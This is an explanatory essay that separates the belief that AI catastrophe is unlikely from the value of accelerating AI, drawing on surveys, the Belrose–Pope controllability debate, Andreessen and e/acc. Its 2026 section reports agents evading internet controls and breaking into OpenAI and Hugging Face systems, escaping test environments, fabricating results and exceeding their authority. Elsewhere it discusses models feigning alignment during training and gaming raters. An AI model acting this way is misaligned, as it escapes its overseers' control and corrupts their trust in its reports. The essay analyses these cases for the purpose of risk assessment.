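# Low-risk beliefs and pro-acceleration values in the AI debate: how to tell them apart

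## Two claims that both pass for AI optimism

"AI optimism" is a loose name for hopeful views about advanced artificial intelligence. It belongs to a long-running argument over whether AI systems more capable than people could destroy humanity, and over whether governments and companies should slow down the work of building them. A hopeful view on either matter can earn someone the name of optimist. At their shortest, the two views are:

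- AI is very unlikely to kill us.
- Slowing AI down is wrong.

The researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think AI is very unlikely to kill us. In late 2023 they launched a website called AI Optimism and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who thinks that figure is far too low, quotes them as calling it "a tail risk worth considering" in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). The investor Marc Andreessen plainly states a different view, that slowing AI is wrong, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023): "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives."

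Belrose and Pope estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and evidence about how AI systems behave and how well their makers can control them could push their 1% up or down. Andreessen addresses whether to slow AI down, which no finding about the behaviour of AI systems settles by itself. His claim that a delay would cost lives is a forecast, and it could turn out wrong. In the next sentence he makes a value judgement, calling such deaths "a form of murder". He does not weigh them against the deaths a catastrophe would cause, so his forecast could be true whether the chance of catastrophe were zero or 20%.

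In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and asked about risk and timing separately. One question was how much they agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Another was when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The choices ranged from never to as fast as possible, and respondents could combine any answer on risk with any answer on timing.

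### The terms

*Catastrophic AI risk* means the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control. The definition excludes many other reasonable worries, such as lost jobs, biased algorithms and disinformation.

*p(doom)* is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field cites published estimates ranging from effectively zero, from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, to 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. People often give a number without specifying the outcome, the time frame, or the policy they are assuming, so two people who both say 10% may mean quite different things.

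The *low-risk belief* is the empirical claim that the probability of an AI catastrophe is small. Belrose and Pope's 1% counts as small, but whether a 1% risk is acceptable is a separate question. A 1% chance of losing the roughly eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so someone could accept that estimate and still want a great deal of caution.

The *pro-acceleration value* is the claim that faster AI development is good even if the risk is not small. A person who wants speed only because she thinks AI is harmless does not hold this value, since she would stop supporting faster development if she came to think AI was dangerous.

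How soon her support would lapse depends on her *risk threshold*, the probability of catastrophe above which she would stop supporting development. An unconditional accelerationist has no threshold, because no probability would change his mind. Everyone else has one, though few people state it. Two supporters of fast development who both put the risk at 1% may sound identical in a debate, but if one would stop at 2% and the other at 50%, fairly modest bad news would make them disagree about whether development should continue.

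### Four positions, all of them occupied

People fall into four groups, depending on whether they judge the risk from AI to be low or high and whether they want faster development. Andreessen judges the risk low and wants faster development. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published through his venture capital firm, a16z, he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" and wants to drive AI into the economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can".

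Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Eurasia Review's summary, they argue that advanced AI is catastrophically dangerous by default because competition guarantees that somebody will cut corners. They want governments to halt its development.

A less vocal position holds that AI is low-risk but does not push to accelerate it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat AI as a technology that people can control by fairly ordinary means, describe its spread through safety-critical fields as slow, and do not make speeding up that spread a goal. They fit the position only loosely, because their case rests on how institutions adopt new tools rather than on a stated probability.

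The remaining cell, high risk combined with a wish for speed, is the hardest to find named examples for. Byrnes reports that some people want AGI to be as capable and independent as possible even if humanity goes extinct, because they see AI as the next step of evolution. He adds that mercifully few people think this, and he names none. The nearest thing to a manifesto for this cell is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a founding text of effective accelerationism (e/acc), the online movement that wants to speed up technological and AI progress. It professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. But it gives no probability of catastrophe, and readers disagree about how likely its writers think one is. According to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, accelerationists think the risks are very low or nonexistent.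 A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* likewise reads e/acc as a philosophy of "alignment by default", in which markets would steer AI away from killing everyone because that would destroy so much value. On either reading, e/acc belongs in the same cell as Andreessen, which leaves only the small group Byrnes describes in the high-risk cell.

| | Wants faster development | Does not push for faster development |
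| --- | --- | --- |
| **Judges the risk low** | Andreessen, in his a16z essay | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| **Judges the risk high** | The few who, as Byrnes reports, would accept extinction as evolution's next step | Yudkowsky and Soares |

The columns show what people want, but not why. We can't tell from Andreessen's place in the grid whether he holds the pro-acceleration value, because someone who thinks AI is safe has never had to decide how much danger he would accept.

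We learn very little about how risky someone thinks AI is, or which policies they favor, from hearing that they are an AI optimist. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, also calls himself a techno-optimist, but objects that long-term hope about technology is no reason to ignore its risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term differently in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), where technology optimists are people who expect AGI to arrive and pessimists are people who think it impossible. Clark is an optimist in this sense and describes himself as frightened. In everyday English, the word can also mean someone who tends to expect a good outcome whatever the odds.

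### Why neither claim entails the other

Suppose a government proposes a one-year slowdown, and two people, Ines and Karl, have to vote on it. (The numbers are invented.)

Ines puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and thinks a year of extra safety work would lower it to 0.5%. With eight billion lives at stake, that reduction means 40 million fewer expected deaths. She values this more than getting better medicine and faster growth a year earlier, so she votes for the slowdown.

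Karl puts the chance at 20% and thinks the year would bring it down to 19%. That would avert 80 million expected deaths, twice as many as in Ines's estimate. But Karl votes against the delay because he cares a great deal about what AI makes possible and judges that getting it a year sooner is worth more than lowering the chance by one percentage point.

Ines thinks the risk from AI is low but does not want its development to go faster, while Karl thinks the risk is high and wants it to go faster anyway. Many people would find Karl's values alarming, but neither of them has made a logical mistake. So "AI is very unlikely to kill us" does not imply "slowing AI is wrong", and a person can assert the second while denying the first.

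The example also shows which arguments could change a vote. Evidence that AI is easier to control than Karl supposed might lower his estimate of the risk from 20% to 2%, but he would still vote no. Evidence that the slowdown would achieve nothing would turn Ines against it without changing her values. A third voter could share Karl's 20% estimate and Ines's values and still vote no, because she expects the slowdown to hand the lead to a more careless developer and so raise the risk. Her estimate and her vote would both match Karl's, so a vote against the slowdown from someone who fears AI can come from unusual values or from an ordinary belief about what delay would do.

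### What a complete argument for speed contains

The voters needed more than a p(doom) to reach a decision, and so does anyone who argues that development should go faster. A complete argument supplies four things:

1. **A probability.** How likely is a catastrophe if development carries on at its present pace?
2. **An effect of delay.** How much would that probability fall or rise if development slowed by a stated time?
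3. **A scale of values.** How bad is the catastrophe, compared with the benefits that a delay would postpone or lose?
4. **A policy.** Which law, treaty or company decision does the speaker support or oppose?

Speakers most easily leave out which policy they mean, because "faster" already sounds like one. Refusing a pause, repealing a safety rule, subsidising computer chips and publishing a model for anyone to download are different policies, and each could change the risk by a different amount, so an argument for one does not carry over to the others.

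Andreessen's a16z essay is a useful example because it is more complete than most. He gives no probability that AI will decide to kill us, but his comparison of AI to a toaster leaves little doubt that he thinks it is close to zero. That is only one kind of catastrophic AI risk. He accepts that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, and he notes that making a bioweapon is already a crime, but he never estimates how likely a catastrophe from such misuse is.

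He makes two arguments about the effect of delay. The first is that defenders can use AI too, in cybersecurity and against biological attack, so holding AI back would weaken them as well as the attackers. The second is that China is building AI for what he describes as authoritarian population control, so a slower West might lose the race. The defensive argument bears directly on the chance of a catastrophe. The China argument concerns a different bad outcome, global dominance by an authoritarian state, which may be reason enough to hurry but doesn't help establish whether speed makes extinction more or less likely.

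His values show when he calls the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation" to ourselves, our children and our future, and when he says we should maximise productivity and human potential. He proposes winning the race with China, pushing for AI to be used throughout the economy, relying on existing law against misuse and putting effort into defensive uses.

All four parts are there in some form, but a reader cannot work out Andreessen's risk threshold. It is unclear whether he would still want to go as fast and hard as possible if someone persuaded him that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone. He would need a different argument for doing so, because so much of the essay depends on the danger from AI itself being imaginary, and he does not say what that argument would be.

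Belrose and Pope's 1% is only a probability. To get from it to a view on speed, a reader has to add the other three parts, which people may fill in very differently, as Ines and Karl do. The line in Andreessen's manifesto about deceleration causing deaths gives a harm from delay and a moral judgment of that harm, but no probability of catastrophe to weigh against them.

### How the two claims came to share a name

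The claims entered the public debate within about a year and a half of each other. The e/acc notes date from July 2022, and The Independent places the movement's beginnings in that summer, when Guillaume Verdon began sketching out its philosophy under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, and *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'* (Guzman, 2023) described it that day as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed on 16 October, with Beff Jezos at the top of its list of "patron saints". Belrose and Pope's AI Optimism site appeared in November. In Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope says that he and others who "do not think we are doomed" wanted to put their perspective before the public, an aim that concerns risk rather than pace. By 2026 the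 dispute had turned to whether the leading developers should slow down. That July, The AI Daily Brief's *AI Optimism vs AI Pessimism* (2026) covered "Plan A", a scenario for how the United States and China might coordinate a slowdown. The newsletter's title presents the week's debate as a contest between optimists and pessimists, but Ines, at 1%, might well support such a plan, and Karl, at 20%, would probably oppose it.

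## Stating the risk claim so that evidence can test it

Ines put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and Karl put it at 20%, but neither of them gave a date. If Ines was thinking of the next ten years and Karl of the next two hundred, they may not disagree about the risk at all. Anyone who says that the risk from AI is low can make the claim testable by answering four questions:

1. Which outcome? The death of everyone, a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive, and a disaster that kills a great many people have different probabilities.
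2. By when? A steady risk of 0.1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over a century.
3. Under what policy? The number may assume that companies carry on as they are, or that governments step in once the danger becomes obvious.
4. What observation would change the number, and by how much?

A full answer might be: "I put the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 at 1%, assuming governments regulate it about as lightly as they do now. I'd raise that to 3% if a model escaped its developer's control with all its safeguards switched on." The estimate may be wrong, but a critic can see what evidence would count against it.

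The last question matters most, because nobody can test a forecast of extinction by waiting for the result. The evidence has to come from earlier events that are more likely if the danger is real. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how far such an event should move an estimate. We write the probability as odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the event is in a world heading for catastrophe than in a world that is not. If the ratio is 3, Ines's odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, which takes her estimate from 1% to about 3%. Karl's odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which takes his from 20% to about 43%. Both have updated correctly, even though Karl's estimate rose much more.

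In practice people also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Someone who expects AI systems to misbehave in testing whether or not a catastrophe is coming will put the ratio close to 1, so seeing misbehavior will hardly change their estimate of the risk.

### From 5% to 19% in one survey

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They wrote three versions of a question about extinction, and each respondent who got the question saw only one.

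| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The question about control describes a narrower event than the general question. If people die out because they can't control AI, AI advances have caused their extinction, but extinction in a war fought with obedient AI weapons would count only under the general wording. The narrower event therefore can't be more probable, yet its median estimate is twice as high and its mean is 3.2 points higher. With groups of this size, the gap in means is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022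 survey had the same two medians. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the danger easier to picture. Adding a 100-year limit didn't change the median, so either respondents expect any catastrophe to come within a century or they gave the date little thought.

Grace and colleagues also asked nearly all respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. This category covers at least as much as extinction and disempowerment, and respondents had to take the technology for granted, so we would expect a higher figure than 16.2%. The researchers regard the answers as mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians. But writers can accurately quote either 5% or 19.4% from the same survey,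 depending on whether they want a low or high number. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of AI extinction risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events.

"Risk" can also refer to harms other than extinction. In the same survey, 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Someone could agree with them and still put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, since a virus might kill fifty million people without wiping out humanity. Expecting AI to turn out well is also different from thinking the risk is low. About 68% of respondents judged good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance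 to an extremely bad one.

Differences in wording may explain a little of the disagreement over Belrose and Pope's 1% estimate. Byrnes introduces it as the risk of human extinction, but he then rejects as too low a 1% chance "that there will ever be a catastrophic AI takeover". People might survive a takeover, and "ever" sets no time limit. However, Byrnes is so much more pessimistic than Belrose and Pope that most of the gap between their estimates would probably remain if they used the same wording.

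### The case that AI is easy to control

Belrose and Pope give their reasons in the essay *AI is easy to control*. They argue that most children grow up reasonably kind even though parents and teachers have only crude tools, such as rewards, punishments and role models, and that developers have much better tools for shaping an AI.

One is that developers can read and change every one of a neural network's weights, the huge set of numbers that determines how it turns an input into an output. Belrose and Pope therefore call AI a "white box" and the brain a black box. The standard training method, gradient descent, calculates which way to nudge each weight so that the network scores slightly better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Belrose and Pope conclude that a network with a secret plan to kill you would tend to lose that plan in training, because gradient descent would reuse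 the plan's circuitry to improve performance.

*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that having a network's weights is very far from understanding them, and that research into what networks do internally moves slowly. Byrnes says a satisfying explanation of why a language model answers "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades of work, whereas aircraft designers could quickly explain why a plane pitches to the left. He also doubts that training would remove the murder plot, since people can harbour a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. Belrose answered that she saw no reason to expect the human reward system to erase such desires.

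The AI safety researcher Sam Marks, in a comment under *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, took a position between them. He agreed that gradient descent makes it harder for a network to keep up thinking that doesn't help its score, but he was not confident that this rules out a model that behaves well when it detects that it is in training and follows other goals afterwards. The disagreement is about whether a hidden plan lowers the network's score during training. A plan that takes up useful circuitry does, but a plan to behave perfectly until release might lower it very little.

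Developers also choose what an AI system sees, and they can run the same experiment thousands of times, resetting its memory after each run so that it can't adapt. Byrnes objects that a person lying in bed can work out something new about string theory with no fresh input, so control over what a system sees may give little control over what it comes to think. Future systems may also keep learning as they work, as brains do, in which case the system developers are using is no longer quite the one they tested. Belrose replies that experimenters can let a system keep learning during the tests and see what happens. That seems right for a week of learning, but Byrnes thinks the better comparison is with how much a person's values change over years.

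Marks accepted that the experiments are a real advantage, and he is optimistic about AI systems that are not much smarter than the smartest people. He worries about far smarter systems that behave well in the laboratory and are then deployed in the world, where nobody can monitor much of what they do.

Belrose and Pope see control over reward as the other great advantage. Evolution fixed what the human brain finds rewarding, but "when it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system". Marks asks what a system learns from the rewards we give it. If raters press a thumbs-up button whenever, and only when, an answer makes them happy, we can't tell from the training data whether the system has learned to please people or to get the button pressed. The difference appears only once the system is capable enough to get the button pressed some other way, for instance by slipping in errors that the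 raters miss. On this account, good behaviour in weaker models is poor evidence that stronger ones will behave well.

Many pessimists draw an analogy with evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. In 2023 Pope won a $50,000 first prize from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for an essay against one such argument, as Oregon State University reports. That argument predicts a "sharp left turn", in which AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its values no longer match ours. Pope holds that human abilities grew suddenly for reasons specific to evolution. Genes changed slowly while individuals learned fast, so once people could pass on what they had learned, knowledge accumulated far faster than genes could change. He argues that AI training has no such gap, because developers directly adjust the system that does the learning.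 Marks agrees that the comparison with evolution is misleading in many respects. If they are right, pessimists lose one of their best-known arguments, but that alone doesn't show that AI is safe.

Belrose and Pope extend their case to superhuman AI because they think each generation of controllable AI can help people control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that this works if each generation can make sure that the next one shares its aims. Developers might only manage to monitor and restrict a new model closely enough to get useful work out of it without a disaster, while its aims remain hostile. Such a model could act against them as soon as its work became too difficult for anyone to check. Marks guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope. He thought a risk estimate below 1% looked wrong without a concrete proposal for how one generation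 would align the next.

Byrnes's main objection applies even if Belrose and Pope are right that AI is technically easy to control. He expects somebody to build an AI that pursues a goal relentlessly, to win a war, to get rich, or just to see what happens. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the essay convinces a reader that control is 99% likely to be technically easy. If she thinks there is still a 5% chance of catastrophe in that case, because someone doesn't use the method, her total is already about 5%. To bring it down to 1%, Belrose and Pope need an argument about what people and companies will do as well as one about neural networks.

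Byrnes also wants Belrose and Pope to disavow their essay if the most powerful future AI doesn't learn the way today's language models do. Belrose flatly denied that their arguments depend on this, saying they hold in a very wide range of cases as long as developers align AI by white-box optimisation. We can check whether new systems meet that condition as they appear. We can also check whether they continue the trend Pope described in 2023, when he wrote that each new OpenAI assistant had been more robustly aligned than the last and that he saw no strong reason for this to reverse suddenly.

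### The claim that software wants nothing

In his a16z essay, Andreessen reaches his low-risk belief without any of this engineering. He thinks the fear that AI will decide to kill us is a category error, a mistake about what sort of thing AI is. Animals, he argues, want things because billions of years of evolution primed them to fight for survival. He says AI is mathematics and code, no more alive than a toaster, so it has no goals, including the goal of killing us.

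If an AI system lied to its operators, hid copies of itself and resisted every attempt to switch it off, Andreessen could still consistently say that the system wanted nothing. No behavior could then count against his claim, so we can't use it to predict what AI systems will do. In the same essay, he complains that people who fear AI never say what would falsify their hypothesis, which is a reasonable complaint that also applies to his own argument.

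The fear of AI doesn't depend on AI wanting things in Andreessen's sense. A chess program can capture a queen without having any feelings about winning. Byrnes uses "really really wants" to describe what an AI does: it reasons from ends to means, finds unexpected solutions and invents tools when it needs them. When an audience asked Clark whether his own fear of AI depended on the systems being self-aware or sentient, he said it didn't at all.

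The essay also describes AI inconsistently. In his annotations, Alan Jacobs points out that Andreessen promises "infinitely compassionate" AI tutors when he describes the benefits but treats AI as mere code when he discusses the dangers. Jacobs calls this a bait and switch.

Andreessen makes one testable claim, that people control AI. Stated strictly, this means that AI systems will not pursue an objective by means that their developers have forbidden and tried to block. A looser version is that they may occasionally do so, but people will always be able to stop them before the harm becomes catastrophic. The strict version implies definite predictions about the next few years. The looser one is more relevant to the risk of extinction, but it is much harder to test in advance.

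### What the events of 2026 add

An incident in July 2026 contradicted the strict version of the claim. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

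Someone who thinks the risk is low can still point to some details of the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the evaluation. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's account of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Someone who thinks the risk is low can add that OpenAI had turned down some of the safeguards, and that breaking into a company's computers falls far short of killing everyone.

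A critic will find the lack of malice worrying, because in Marks's example of the thumbs-up button, a system without malice still pursues a score by means nobody intended. The critic can also point out that OpenAI could read every weight in these models and chose how to train them. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack, and the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. This is close to what Byrnes feared, that people would have a means of control and not use it.

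The incident is good evidence against the idea that AI is easy to control in practice, at least under commercial pressure and in experimental settings. It is weaker evidence about whether white-box methods would have worked if OpenAI had applied them thoroughly, and weaker still about extinction. A low-risk believer might reasonably judge such an attack 1.5 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, which would raise her estimate of that risk from 1% to about 1.5%. But she would have to explain why she didn't consider it stronger evidence.

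The public record also has gaps. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Readers depend mainly on OpenAI's own account for the two months in which the behaviour developed.

The attack was not an isolated event. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already collected 44 cases at the big AI companies in which an agent went against what its user wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up its results. These cases show that the problem recurs across companies. But someone who believes the risk is low will ask how many times agents ran without incident, and without that number we can't calculate a rate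 or tell whether agents are becoming easier to control.

In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its authority in internal tests. Someone who believes the risk is low can see this as testing working as intended, as when a drug fails a trial. A critic can cite it as evidence against Pope's trend of ever more robustly aligned assistants, since a newer and more capable model had a problem with the most basic kind of obedience. One model doesn't establish a trend, and agents in 2026 had far more freedom to act than the chatbots Pope was writing about, but he did not expect this kind of result. The decision to hold the model back was also OpenAI's own, as were its pauses in training that year, and a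 more careless company might have released it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, includes a rating for misalignment risk. In 2025 Anthropic had judged the risk of sabotage by its models to be very low but not negligible. Belrose and Pope's view predicts a run of low ratings for increasingly capable models, so a believer can count each low rating as modest support. A critic will reply that the company selling the model wrote the rating, and that it covers one model in its current uses, while p(doom) covers every model that anyone will ever build. A low rating is also much more reassuring if the model has the skill to do serious damage unnoticed and consistently doesn't use it than if it lacks that skill, because the next model may have it.

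The two sides can still read the same events differently, so they should say beforehand what would change their minds. A useful test would be whether models in ordinary public use, with every safeguard on, bypass their limits and keep going after people try to stop them. Belrose and Pope should be surprised if that became common, and Byrnes should be somewhat reassured if it stayed rare while the models became much more capable.

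### How much evidence is enough to call a risk low

A believer and a critic who agree that the risk is 1% may still disagree about whether that is "low", and the philosopher Richard Rudner would say that evidence can't resolve the disagreement. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before going ahead, that they would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, and it is an objection to cleanly separating beliefs about AI risk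 from values.

Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argued that values come in even earlier, when scientists decide what their evidence is. She discussed studies of the toxic chemical dioxin in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who worries more about missing a danger than raising a false alarm may be more likely to classify a borderline slide as a tumour. AI incidents can require similar judgements. If an agent deletes a file to finish a job, someone has to decide whether it acted against its user's intentions or made a clumsy attempt to help.

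In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. The same hypothesis bears on many decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others. A vaccine that is 99% likely to be uncontaminated might be fine for a laboratory experiment but unacceptable for a school. On this view, an AI researcher should say "1%" rather than "low", and Ines and Karl can each apply their own values to the number.

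Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that someone who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and so has judged the evidence for it strong enough. Jeffrey could answer that being 1% confident is a state of mind, which doesn't require accepting a further hypothesis. I'd side with Jeffrey on the logic if people's reported probabilities could always be checked against observed frequencies.

 

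A vaccine manufacturer can test thousands of batches and find out whether about one in a hundred of those given a 1% risk of contamination are contaminated. Nobody has a comparable record of civilisations that built superhuman AI. A forecaster torn between 0.5% and 3% therefore has very little evidence for choosing between them, and her feelings about extinction, or about the cures that a delay would postpone, may decide the matter without her noticing. If a change of wording can double the median estimate among AI researchers, a strong preference could plausibly shift an estimate by as much.

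Jeffrey's advice makes the influence of values on AI forecasts easier to find, though it doesn't remove it. If a forecaster puts the probability of extinction by 2100 under present policy at 1%, rather than calling the risk "low", a critic can ask for the evidence, the range of figures that would have been equally reasonable, and the likelihood ratio for each new incident. Forecasters can also predict frequent events in the near future, such as how many deployed agents will break out of their limits next year. These predictions can be checked against observed frequencies. People who keep getting them wrong deserve less trust about extinction, though a good record on small incidents doesn't guarantee good judgement about it.

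A forecaster who fears extinction may raise their estimate of the risk, and one who fears missing out on cures that AI could help find may lower theirs. But whether AI causes human extinction by 2100 doesn't depend on who makes the forecast.

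## What "faster is better" can mean

Someone can state her risk estimate as precisely as Jeffrey would like and still leave us guessing why she wants AI to go faster. She may want it because she thinks the danger is small, or she may want it anyway. We can find out by raising the danger and changing nothing else:

> Suppose building superhuman AI in the next ten years has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and waiting fifty years would remove the danger. If all goes well, AI does everything you hope for, whether we wait or not. Would you go ahead now? Would you still go ahead if the chance were 5%, 20% or 60%?

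The figure at which she says no is her risk threshold.

The question specifies that waiting works, because someone who thinks a pause achieves nothing might go ahead at 60% without valuing speed. It also keeps the benefits the same, because someone who hears "60%" may otherwise imagine a more powerful technology, with better medicines, and accept the higher risk for that reason. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI startup and favours faster development, points out that nearly every account of how AI might kill everyone assumes extremely capable AI, which could also do an enormous amount of good.

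An unconditional accelerationist would go ahead whatever the risk, but Barnett has written that he probably would not accept an extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk even to cure ageing. His limit for that benefit is therefore probably below 40 points, though it could still be much higher than most people's.

Many people never give a threshold. Truthdig quotes Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, as saying that an existential catastrophe from AGI has a "zero or near zero probability". That estimate doesn't tell us his threshold. Someone who believes it may see no point in discussing a 60% risk, but they could still say what they would do if the risk were that high.

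When a speaker gives no threshold, we can look at her reasons for wanting speed, because some reasons stop applying as the danger rises and others don't.

### Following the "will of the universe"

The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which grew out of conversations among the movement's founders, including Verdon and another pseudonymous writer, Bayeslord, give e/acc a foundation in physics. We can set out the argument like this:

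1. When an outside source keeps feeding energy into matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of the energy and turns more of it into entropy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are all results of this process.
3. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations.
4. Competition in free markets moves us towards those futures better than control from the top.
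5. We should go in the direction the universe favours.
6. So we should speed up technology, including AI, and let markets decide how to use it.

Only step 5 is a value claim. Steps 1 to 4 describe how the world works, and physicists, biologists and economists could show they are wrong.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* goes through England's mathematics, finds no mistake in it, and argues that it doesn't support step 3. The mathematics begins with a relation that the physicist G. E. Crooks published in 1999. Leaving out some detail, it is:

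probability of a process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = e^ΔS

ΔS is the entropy the process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. When billiard balls roll to a halt, friction warms the cloth slightly and ΔS is enormous. That heat could in principle set the balls rolling again, but nobody will ever see it happen.

England extends this relation to compare two states a system might end up in. Four things affect which is more likely: how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the system can move between its starting point and that state, how much work it dissipates on average along the way, and how much the dissipation varies from one route to another. More dissipation makes a state more likely if the other three are equal. The e/acc notes leave out that condition when they claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter turns more energy into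 entropy.

Thermodynamics determines which way a process can run by itself, but not how fast. The speed depends on how easily the system can get from one state to another, which is the subject of kinetics, the study of rates. At ordinary temperature and pressure, graphite is more stable than diamond, yet diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. This is a serious gap in an argument for speed. Even if physics guaranteed a galaxy full of intelligent life in the end, we would still have to decide whether to build AGI in 2030 or 2080.

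The mathematics also applies only to systems driven from outside, as sunlight drives the Earth. As far as anyone knows, nothing drives the universe as a whole. High dissipation doesn't guarantee life either. Mercury receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy in total as the Earth does, but it is lifeless. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* also calculates that throwing a heap of nutrients into a black hole would produce far more entropy than feeding it to bacteria, so a duty to help the universe produce entropy, taken literally, would require throwing the Earth into a black hole.

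Verdon would surely refuse, since the notes call for civilisations that convert energy "to utility at grander and grander scales". But we can't work out from thermodynamics what counts as utility, so we need some other basis for judging what is worth having.

Even if step 3 is right and the universe does favour smarter civilisations, it doesn't follow that we should help. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought". A reader of the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrated it with a doctor who won't treat a middle-aged woman's cancer. The doctor explains the nitrogen cycle and tells her that the "will of the universe" is for her body to nourish younger living things. His biology may be correct, but it doesn't justify refusing to treat her. Similarly, for most of history many infants died of natural causes, and we were right to prevent such deaths.

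It is also unclear why we would need to help the universe produce smarter civilisations. If its tendency to produce them is as strong as gravity, no regulator can hold them back and we needn't hurry. But if regulation can slow them down, we have a choice, and we need a reason for choosing speed.

Someone in e/acc could repair the argument by replacing step 5 with the value that more intelligence and consciousness in the universe is good. The passages in the notes about carrying the light of consciousness to the stars suggest that Verdon believes this, and many people share this value. But someone who holds it should fear any accident that would destroy human and machine intelligence together, so at some level of risk she should want to slow down. She should also worry about a future run by machines that feel nothing. The notes dismiss that worry by claiming that "zombie" intelligences would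 lose out to conscious ones, which is another empirical claim, and nobody has shown it to be true.

The case for markets in step 4 has a similar weakness. The notes cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. In Lex Fridman's interview *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon credits the adaptability of companies to "trying new things and shedding old things that didn't work". That works well for companies because competitors can learn from one that fails, but humanity has no competitors that could learn from its failure.

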